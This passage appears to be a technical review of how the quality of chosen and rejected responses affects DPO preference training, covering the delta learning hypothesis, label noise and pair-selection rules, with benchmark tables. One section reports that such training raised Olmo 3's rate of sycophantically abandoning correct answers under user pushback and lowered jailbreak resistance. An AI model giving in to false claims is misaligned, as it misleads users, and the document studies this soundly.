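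To defend their choice of Skywork, Pan et al. compared it with a language model judge on the *Tulu 3* version of UltraFeedback. The two ranked the responses to 10,000 prompts differently. This version has only two responses per prompt, so a disagreement would mean opposite labels on the same pair, and the comparison could have tested label accuracy directly. Pan et al. report no scores for it, but say that the model trained on Skywork's selections performed better. He et al. found the opposite result when they compared a Skywork reward model with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

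The study's main experiments do not vary label accuracy. The chosen response is always the one with the higher Skywork score, so every label is correct by the study's own standard. Some labels would be wrong by another standard, but nobody measured how many. The results therefore show that, at least for chat, the quality of the chosen response matters more than the quality of the rejected response or the gap between them. How much wrong labels would have harmed a model trained on the same responses was not measured.

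The benefit of better chosen responses also depends on the annotator. A less accurate annotator picks worse responses from the same pool, so a developer using one would get only part of the improvement that Pan and colleagues measured.

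## Can a model learn from responses worse than its own?

Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect DPO to make a model write much better responses than the chosen ones it was trained on. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that it can. They trained the same model that Pan and colleagues used, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on pairs written entirely by smaller models that were about as good as it was, or worse. Training on their best dataset worked as well as training on one built with GPT-4o and models of around 70 billion parameters. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they emphasize different benchmarks and partly because the quality gap between the responses in a pair also affects how many labels are right in the second study.

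### The hypothesis

The delta in the hypothesis's name is the quality gap. Geng and colleagues propose that preference training on some natural preference pairs makes a model better than the chosen response, even though that response is no better than what the model already writes. SFT on such a response would harm the model or at best do nothing.

A model can learn from responses worse than its own because DPO favours whatever is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. Suppose a model already checks its arithmetic in 60% of its answers, while the chosen responses do so 40% of the time and the rejected ones 20%. Imitating the chosen responses would make the model check less often, but DPO would push it to check more.

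The claim is only that some pairs of responses worse than a model's own can improve it, and earlier work had found some evidence for this. Geng and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who trained models on pairs of wrong answers in which one was less wrong than the other. The models got better at solving knowledge puzzles and writing biographies.

In their first test, Geng and colleagues removed the responses of the strongest models from UltraFeedback. The strongest model left in the dataset, Vicuna-33B, had a lower Chatbot Arena rating (1091) than the two models they trained, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (1103) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1176). SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 3B model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0 and the 8B model's from 63.9 to 56.1. Training instead with DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses raised the averages to 59.0 and 64.5.

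This doesn't quite prove the hypothesis. A lower-rated model still writes some answers that are better than a higher-rated model's. GPT-4's scores also determined which responses were chosen, so the data had a strong annotator even if weaker models wrote the responses.

### Two controlled experiments

For a stricter test, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response, which a program can count. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with an exact number of headings and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. They then used new prompts to request bold sections without specifying how many.

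| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it write fewer headings, but training it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two made it write 81. Reversing the labels cut the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the increase came from the difference within the pairs.

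The trained model made nearly every word a heading, so a response with 81 headings is a success only by this artificial standard. The pairs show that three headings are better than two, but not how many are too many. The model can therefore go beyond the responses in its data, including well past the point where more headings help.

The second experiment compared responses by their overall quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 prompts, always picking the most likely next word. The 8B model then trained with DPO, using its own answers as the chosen responses and the 3B model's as the rejected ones, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. From the same starting point, SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

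A gain of 0.4 points is small enough to be chance, although seven of the eight benchmarks improved. The 1.1-point difference between the two label orders is better evidence, because both use the same texts.

### A recipe without an annotator

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full training pipeline. They kept the starting model and prompts of Tülu 3 and replaced the responses and labels. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. They always counted the larger model's response as better, so no annotator read the responses. This setup saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o fees and about 94% of the computation needed to generate the responses.

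| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 | 12.2 | 71.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 | 72.5 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 | 75.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 | 42.6 |
| Tülu 3's own data | – | 63.0 | 32.8 | 80.4 | 42.6 |

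(Averages are over 11 benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems.)

All three weak datasets improved the model, including the one whose chosen responses came from a model that scored 11.4 points lower. The weak data and Tülu 3's data seem to have performed about equally well. The weak data led by 0.4 points, but their score of 63.4 was the best of five runs with different random seeds, and Tülu 3's score also came from its best run.

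Qwen 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, twice as high as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so Tülu's gain in mathematics could be ordinary learning from a better source. The benchmarks on which Qwen was worse are better evidence for the hypothesis. On IFEval, Qwen scored 64.0 and Tülu 71.3, yet training on Qwen's responses raised Tülu to 78.6. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen was only slightly ahead of Tülu with 17.8, and the trained model scored 36.1, about twice Qwen's score.

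Other skills improved little or not at all. Scores on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 86.2 to between 83.7 and 84.7 with each of the four datasets, including Tülu 3's.

The recipe also raised the average of another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0. Training that model on its developers' preference data, which they had made with much stronger models, gave 54.8. Replacing DPO with SimPO, a related loss that needs no frozen copy of the starting model, gave Tülu an average of 62.4.

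### Model size as a label

Model size is a crude label, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. Geng and colleagues tested how much this mattered by having GPT-4o relabel the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. GPT-4o agreed with the size label on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for size labels.

Few experiments compare two realistic annotators on the same response pairs. In one that does, the annotators agreed on 80.5% of the pairs. Switching annotators therefore changed about a fifth of the labels, as many as in an experiment that flips 20% of them, but the average barely moved. The agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy, and the responses in many of the disputed pairs were probably close in quality.

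The averages are similar, but scores on individual benchmarks differ more. GPT-4o's labels raised the TruthfulQA score from 57.7 to 62.4 and lowered the MATH score from 42.6 to 40.6. They also lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score. Geng and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's bias towards long answers. They argue that the benchmark's length correction penalized the model trained on GPT-4o's labels, whose answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts were about 200 characters longer.

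Under this correction, longer answers should lose only if the extra text adds little. But the explanation fits the data, in which the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected ones 777, partly because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Size labels therefore favoured the shorter response on average, and an annotator that preferred longer responses would have reversed some of them.

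If this is right, GPT-4o made the more harmful kind of error, which favours a particular type of response. Labels based on model size don't depend on how a response reads, so they can't favour long answers for that reason, but they do favour anything the larger model does more often, whether or not it improves the answer.

### Why wrong labels need not prevent learning

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model that answers yes-or-no questions. Each question is a list $x$ of $d$ random numbers. The right answer is yes if a weighted sum of the numbers is positive, and $\theta^*$ is the list of correct weights. A model has its own list of weights. Both lists can be pictured as arrows in $d$ dimensions, and the model's error rate depends only on the angle between them. At 90 degrees the model is right half the time, no better than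 guessing, and at 36 degrees it is right 80% of the time.

Two teachers answer every question. The stronger teacher's answer is always chosen and the weaker teacher's is always rejected, just as with model size. Training on one question changes the student's weights by an amount proportional to

$$(y_c - y_r)\,x,$$

where an answer $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. When the teachers agree, this is zero and the student learns nothing. When they disagree, the student moves towards the stronger teacher's answer, even if it is wrong.

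Suppose the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The stronger teacher alone is right on 28% of the questions (0.7 × 0.4), and the weaker one alone on 18% (0.3 × 0.6). They are both right or both wrong on the remaining 54%, where the labels have no effect. Only 61% of the labels that do have an effect are correct (28/46), but that is more than half, so on average they move the student in the right direction.

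Averaged over all questions, the update is proportional to

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

the stronger teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's, after scaling both to length one. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that these arrows make with $\theta^*$. The part of the update that points along $\theta^*$ is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the stronger teacher really is more accurate. It doesn't matter whether either teacher is better than the student.

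The rest of the update points in other directions and comes from the teachers' mistakes. It does harm if it lines up with the student's own mistakes. The proof shows that training helps, if it stops in time, when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle.$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the three arrows at right angles to $\theta^*$. These parts represent each model's mistakes. The left side is the benefit from the gap between the teachers. The right side measures how closely the difference between the teachers' mistakes matches the student's mistakes.

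In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the right side is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of possible pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy would help a student with 80% accuracy.

However, the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If the mistakes in this example are exactly at right angles, stopping training at the best moment raises the student's accuracy only from 80% to about 80.2%. Training forever turns the student's arrow towards the difference between the teachers, which lowers its accuracy to about 57%, worse than either teacher. The proof therefore explains why weak pairs can help, but not why they raised Tülu's average by six points.

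The assumption of random mistakes is also doubtful for language models, because they train on much of the same text. If the student shares more mistakes with the stronger teacher than with the weaker one, the right side grows and training may do harm. But mistakes that both teachers make cancel out in $e_c - e_r$, which is a reason to take both from the same model family, as Geng and colleagues did.

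### Twenty-one pairs of models

Geng and colleagues tested which quality gaps between chosen and rejected responses work best. They formed all 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and always used the larger model's response as the chosen one. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each pair's dataset, using up to 100,000 prompts. To measure the gaps, they had GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, then took the difference between the two models' average ratings.

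Tülu's average score rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Tülu 3's own data fell on the same curve, although its developers made it very differently. The pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B led to a lower score than expected from their gap, probably because Qwen 1.5B was the only model much weaker than Tülu that supplied chosen responses.

DPO made Tülu worse when the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. In both cases, training lowered the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suggest that lowering both probabilities is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, because the model learns to avoid good answers.

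Wrong labels could also explain the harm. If two models are almost equally good, the larger one writes the better response only slightly more than half the time, so labels based on model size are close to random. Gao and colleagues found that training on random labels made a model slightly worse. Neither explanation makes clear why preferring the 32B model's responses to the 14B model's did no such harm.

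The same problem affects the whole rising part of the curve. When model size determines the label, a wider gap between the models also makes the labels more accurate. Geng and colleagues report GPT-4o's agreement with the size labels for only one of the 21 pairs of models, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the wider gap and how much from fewer wrong labels.

They also looked at the quality of the chosen responses by comparing the best result for each model that wrote them. Going from 1.5B to 3B helped, but going beyond 3B added little. They conclude that chosen responses need to be roughly as good as the trained model's own, and that improving them further has little effect. This comparison favours the larger models, because 72B could be paired with six smaller models and 1.5B with only one. The results levelled off despite this advantage, which strengthens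 the conclusion.

SFT on the same responses, by contrast, helped only when they came from models stronger than Tülu, and it helped more the stronger those models were. Even so, SFT on responses from the 72B model improved Tülu less than DPO did with chosen responses from the 3B model. Tülu had already been through SFT on answers by people and GPT-4o, which may have left it less to gain from imitation.

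### Two conclusions from the same starting model

Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, while Geng and colleagues found that it hardly matters above a fairly low threshold. Much of this disagreement comes from their choice of benchmarks. Improving the chosen responses had by far its largest effect on AlpacaEval 2, where it added 10.7 points. A gain of that size on one benchmark raises an average over 11 benchmarks by only about one point.

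On the other four benchmarks that Pan and colleagues used, the two effects were much closer in size. Improving the chosen responses raised the average by 2.9 points, and making the rejected ones worse raised it by about 2.2.

AlpacaEval 2 results also provide a rough test of their claim that the quality of chosen responses matters most. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in Tülu 3's data at 4.44 out of 5 and those by Qwen 3B at 3.98. If the claim were right, Tülu 3's data should have produced the higher win rate, but it produced 32.8%, compared with 36.1% for Qwen's. Qwen's result is almost the same as the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues reached with their best chosen responses and worst rejected ones.

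These figures aren't enough to answer the question. Geng and colleagues used more prompts, a version of DPO that corrects for length, and carefully tuned settings. Pan and colleagues averaged three runs, while the 36.1% comes from a run selected for its high overall average.

The size of the gap doesn't explain the AlpacaEval 2 results either. Llama 3B and Qwen 3B scored similarly on this benchmark (18.7 and 17.8) and led the smaller models they were paired with by similar margins (9.9 and 10.6 points). But the Llama pairs raised Tülu's win rate to 24.9%, while the Qwen pairs raised it to 36.1%. Some other difference between the responses must have mattered, perhaps their style or the skills in which the larger model was better.

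Pan and colleagues' labels stayed correct by the study's own standard however close the two responses were in quality. Geng and colleagues labeled responses by model size, which produces more wrong labels as the quality gap narrows. The gap should therefore look more important in Geng and colleagues' experiments, even if both teams are right about everything else.

The range of gaps may have differed too, but the two ranges can't be compared directly because one team measured gaps with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 5. If all of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already wide enough to be on the flat part of the curve, widening them further would have done little.

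The threshold for chosen quality may explain some of the remaining conflict. Many of UltraFeedback's original responses came from 2023 models, and the low-quality ones may well have been worse than Tülu's own. Geng and colleagues also found that better chosen responses help below that level. But Pan and colleagues found that the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose another 5.6 points from their high-quality to their best chosen responses, with no sign of levelling off. Scoring Tülu's own responses with the same reward model would show whether that rise was above the threshold.

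Once the chosen responses are about as good as the model's own, better ones probably still improve chat but do little for most other skills. For those skills, it probably matters at least as much that the rejected responses are clearly worse.

### Strong-over-weak pairs in later models

Later developers still paired a larger model with a smaller one but used a much stronger model to write the chosen responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, SFT on the chosen responses lowered the score on every benchmark, while DPO on the pairs produced strong gains in mathematics and coding. Further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers worked better after DPO than after SFT alone.

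This supports the claim that pairs can help where imitation hurts, but it doesn't show that a model can learn from responses worse than its own. Qwen3-32B scored higher than the DPO-trained model on ten of the eleven benchmarks in the comparison. The developers suspect that SFT failed because the model had already trained on even better responses.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference data for the 7B version of Olmo 3 that answers directly contained 125,000 such pairs. Another 125,000 pairs came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as annotator, and the last 10,000 were longer conversations. According to the RLHF Book slides *from research to practice*, the developers made sure the pool included weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one. The slides also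 report that SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, ended up with a similar setup.

### Unwanted differences between the two models

When the larger model's response is always labeled as the better one, DPO can teach any difference between the two models, including unwanted ones. In Geng and colleagues' safety tests, Qwen 3B scored 57.6 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), lower than Qwen 1.5B's 71.1. Training Tülu to prefer the 3B model's responses over the 1.5B model's lowered its score from 90.1 to 74.7.

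The difference between the two Qwen models can't fully explain the drop. Llama 3B resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, but the Llama pairs still lowered Tülu's score to 82.0, and Tülu 3's data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, also contributed.

Blank and colleagues found a clearer case in Olmo 3. They measured how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer when the user objected. For the 7B model, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. The rate was 35% after training on only the pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and 0.6% when the labels on those pairs were reversed. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

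The researchers also trained on data from 15 other pairs of models. The ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate (on a logarithmic scale). They then remade Tülu 3's preference data with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on it. That model's rate of giving in more than doubled, whereas the official Tülu 3 model's rate fell slightly after DPO.

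A more careful annotator probably would not have noticed the problem by reading the pairs. Only 11 of Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and the model did not wrongly give in in any of those 11. When exactly one of the two responses accepted a user's false claim, that response was labelled as the better one only 10.6% of the time.

Removing the 60,000 pairs that an automatic method linked most closely to the behaviour didn't help either. Pairs annotated by GPT-4.1 raised the rate much less. Blank and colleagues recommend drawing responses from many models so that the chosen and rejected responses come from models that give in about equally often.

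## How far apart should the two responses be?

A wide quality gap makes it easy to see which response is better, so the label is usually right, but the model may learn only something obvious from the pair. With a narrow gap, the model can learn a finer distinction, but more of the labels will be wrong. In the experiments described so far, He and colleagues got their best results from moderate gaps, and Geng and colleagues saw the benefit level off at a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Studies that select pairs by their gap mostly agree that near-ties are poor training data for DPO. They agree less about the widest gaps, partly because two responses can be far apart in many ways.

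### Two pairs for one prompt

For example, a user might want an email that politely declines a dinner invitation. In one pair of drafts, the first declines politely and the second accepts. In another pair, both decline politely, but one sounds slightly colder. If the hidden scores differ by 2 in the first pair and by 0.2 in the second, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the label will be correct 88% of the time for the first pair and 55% for the second.

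A developer could ask many annotators about the same pair. For a gap $g$ and a probability $p$ of a correct label, the number of labels needed to make the estimated gap twice its standard error is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{4}{g^2\,p(1-p)}.$$

That comes to about 10 labels for the first pair and 400 for the second.

But a trained model hardly ever accepts an invitation when the user wants to decline it, so the first pair corrects a mistake it rarely makes. The second pair concerns a choice of tone that comes up in every such email. DPO still trains on the first pair, because every pair starts with a margin of zero, even if the model already strongly favours the polite refusal over the acceptance.

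### Best against worst

*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several rules for building pairs. A Llama-2-7B model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and a reward model scored them. One rule paired the best response with the worst, and another paired the best with a random one. A third kept every pair for which $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ exceeded a threshold, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. If the scores are right, $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that the label is correct. A threshold of 0.90 requires a score gap of at least 2.2, and 0.80 requires at least 1.4.

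| Rule | Pairs | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| Best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5 |
| Best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0 |
| All pairs above 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 |
| All pairs above 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 |
| All pairs above 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 |

(AlpacaEval here is the original version, with 300 questions and text-davinci-003 as the opponent.)

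Khaki and colleagues prefer to pair the best response with the worst one rather than a random one, because a random one may be nearly as good as the best. On AlpacaEval, pairing with the worst response was ahead by only 2.5 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 2.6. With questions from the WebGPT dataset, pairing with a random response was ahead by 0.7 points.

Lowering the threshold admits pairs with narrower gaps and also increases the number of pairs, so the last three rows don't separate the effects of these two changes. Khaki and colleagues also cut their datasets to the same size as the others and report that their method still did better on MT-Bench. The best threshold isn't clear. With the WebGPT questions and the same reward model, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 reduced the AlpacaEval win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%.

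The exact minimum gap mattered little in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments from 2024. The trained model wrote several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated them alongside a response of its own. Raising the minimum rating gap from 1 to 5 changed the length-controlled win rate by at most 2.4 points. Each setting was run only once, so even that difference may be due to chance.

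### Choosing from hundreds of responses

The best-against-worst rule picks more extreme pairs as the candidate pool grows. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that this can make the trained model worse. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 45.2% with a pool of 5 responses to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

They looked for a better rule by treating the scores for each prompt as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (not the logistic function here). Four models each wrote 200 responses per prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. For each prompt, the researchers took the highest-scoring response, the lowest-scoring one, and the responses closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. These seven responses form 21 pairs, so they built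 21 datasets per model and trained 84 models with DPO.

Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. A repeat with 400 responses per prompt shows the effect of the gap most clearly, because some of its datasets share the same chosen responses:

| Rejected response (the highest-scoring one is chosen) | Approximate gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | $1\sigma$ | 28.4 |
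| $\mu+\sigma$ | $2\sigma$ | 42.3 |
| $\mu$ | $3\sigma$ | 48.2 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | $4\sigma$ | 48.3 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | $5\sigma$ | 49.1 |
| Lowest-scoring | $6\sigma$ | 42.0 |

(Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.8 before this training. The gaps assume that the highest of 400 scores lies about $3\sigma$ above the mean, as it would on average in a normal distribution.)

Widening the gap between the two responses from one to three standard deviations raised the win rate by 20 points, but widening it from three to five added less than one point. Using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one then lowered the win rate by seven points.

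Xiao and colleagues attribute this last drop to overfitting, since the pairs with the widest gaps had the lowest training loss. They also argue that the loss saturates when the two reward scores are very far apart. That argument doesn't apply directly to DPO, whose loss contains the model's own margin and not the reward model's scores. Another possible explanation is that the worst of 400 responses often fails in an unusual way, such as repeating itself or stopping partway through. Learning to avoid such failures would do little to improve ordinary answers.

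For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of the whole pool as the chosen one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. In a normal distribution it would be closer to $\mu-1.2\sigma$ on average, but the table suggests that the difference hardly matters. With this rule, all four models improved as the pool grew from 5 to 200 responses, although one dropped slightly at the end.

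### Selecting from existing pairs

A developer who already has a preference dataset can keep only the pairs with wide gaps. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that this works because noise in an annotator's scores rarely reverses the label on such a pair. They scored existing pairs with a Skywork reward model and subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. A negative result means the reward model scored the rejected response higher. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

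| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Wide gap, reward model agrees with label | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Almost no gap | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Wide gap, reward model disagrees with label | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Selected by two measures of the gap | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

The second and fourth rows both contain pairs that the reward model scores far apart, but their win rates on UltraFeedback differ by 65 points. A wide gap therefore helped only when the label was correct, and wrong labels on such pairs gave much worse results than near-ties did.

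On HH, the pairs with the widest gaps were no better than random ones, perhaps because the reward model judged this kind of dialogue poorly. Deng and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the margin that a small model assigns to each pair after brief DPO training. They convert each measure into a probability that the label is right and combine the two as if they were independent:

$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

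Combining two probabilities of 0.9 gives 0.99, while combining 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5, so a pair ranks low if the two measures contradict each other. Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5% when trained on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs selected this way, compared with 17.3% on the full dataset and 16.6% on pairs selected by the reward model's gap alone.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite. It keeps the pairs to which a DPO-trained model assigns a small margin, because they produce larger updates, and reports that 10% of the data then works as well as all of it. This is compatible with a preference for wide quality gaps, since a model may not yet have learned to separate two responses that an annotator finds very different, but it conflicts with part of Deng and colleagues' results. When they selected pairs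 by the small model's margin alone, large margins beat near-zero ones on HH and UltraFeedback, though not on TL;DR.

More recent work supports keeping near-ties out of DPO, but not discarding them. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The wider the gap, the higher the win rate. They then used DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, followed by SFT on the chosen responses of the other 7,387 pairs. This worked better than using DPO on all the pairs. A wrong label on a near-tie does little harm in SFT, because the model only imitates the chosen response, which is almost as good as the rejected one.

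### Are the labels on wide pairs more accurate?

In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this with a measure that needs no quality scores. They turned each response into a list of numbers by averaging a language model's internal activations, then measured how similar the two lists in a pair were. They split Anthropic's dialogue data into more similar and less similar halves, and had GPT-4 relabel 200 pairs from each. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels more often on pairs from the less similar half.

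The dissimilar pairs also trained slightly better models. In all six combinations of three models and two datasets, training on the dissimilar half gave a higher win rate than training on the similar half, by 2 to 6 points. But each comparison used only 100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.0074, but their standard errors of 0.042 to 0.045 imply a margin ten times as large, about 7 points, so none of the six differences is convincing on its own. Dissimilar responses also don't always differ widely in quality, since two equally good answers can take quite different approaches.

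*ABC-Align* (2026) reports a similar link between label accuracy and the gap in quality itself. When the true gap between two responses was above the median, a teacher model usually ranked them correctly, and methods that used its labels performed about equally well. The methods differed mainly on closer pairs. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), a judge model picked the better response 55.1% of the time when the quality gap was one point, 63.5% at two points and 64.4% at three. Its accuracy fell to 56.2% at four points, but that figure comes from only 53 pairs.

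### What the difference consists of

A better response is often longer, more heavily formatted and more confident in tone. If a much stronger model writes all the chosen responses, these traits may be the most consistent differences in the data, and a model trained with DPO can learn them more easily than it learns to be correct.

A derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) makes this precise for a simplified model. It describes each response by a list of features $\phi$ and gives the model one adjustable weight per feature. If $v$ is the list of weights, a DPO training step changes $v$ in proportion to

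$$\sigma(-\beta\,v\cdot\delta)\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \phi(y_c) - \phi(y_r).$$

The training step changes the weight on each feature in proportion to how much the two responses differ on that feature. If the chosen response scores one unit higher on correctness and three units higher on length, the weight on length changes three times as much as the weight on correctness. If the responses differ by one unit of correctness and 0.2 units of length, most of the change goes to correctness.

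In 2024, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* tested a way to produce such pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo improved each answer with as few changes as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. For a second dataset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch. For a third, it picked the better of two Llama answers. The chosen and rejected responses in a pair shared on average 43% of their distinct tokens in the first dataset and 24% in the second.

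The researchers trained Llama on each dataset with DPO and with APO-zero, a loss that explicitly makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. They tested the resulting models on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Chosen response | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised by GPT-4 Turbo | −1.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
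| Written from scratch by GPT-4 Turbo | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |
| Better of two answers by Llama | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

(Change in score from before training, averaged over 18 saved versions of the model. The months refer to the 2024 versions of the test.)

Revisions beat answers written from scratch in every column, although GPT-4 Turbo produced both. The fresh answers weren't bad, since SFT on them raised the scores by 0.5 and 2.7 points. They did harm only when DPO or APO-zero contrasted them with Llama's own answers. The quality gap may also have been narrower for revisions, but nobody measured it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the kind of difference from the effect of its size.

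With ordinary DPO, revisions worked no better than pairs of Llama's own answers, and answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts still grew by 966 characters on average. Differences between the two responses don't have to be minimal, since Olmo 3 later gained a lot from DPO on pairs written by two models of very different sizes.

### How much of the benefit comes from accurate labels?

In the Bradley-Terry model, the average update at the start of training is proportional to $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the probability that the label is correct. A wider quality gap therefore strengthens this update only by making the labels more accurate. The feature difference $\delta$ between the two responses also affects the update, because it sets the size and direction of each step.

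Xiao and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the two effects. If ArmoRM's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, about 70% of labels are correct for a gap of one standard deviation, 86% for two and 94% for three. The win rate levelled off at about the same gap as label accuracy. With a gap of two, the model kept 73% of the largest gain, as expected from label errors alone, judging by Wang and colleagues' flip experiments. With a gap of one, it kept only 18%, slightly less than in Wang and colleagues' worst result with 40% of the labels flipped. So wrong labels could explain most of the loss at moderate gaps, but probably not all of it for near-ties. Two excellent responses may differ mostly in ways unrelated to quality. However, the correlation is a guess, and the two studies used different models and tests.

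A narrow gap can be enough when the labels are perfect and the difference is clean, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings. The filtering test by Gao and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of accuracy, because removing close pairs helped only where it also made the labels more accurate. But filtering also reduced the amount of data, so the test doesn't show how much a wider gap helps by itself. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train one model on narrow pairs and another on the same number of wide pairs, with enough labels reversed in the wide set to give both the same error rate.

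## Should the responses come from the model being trained?

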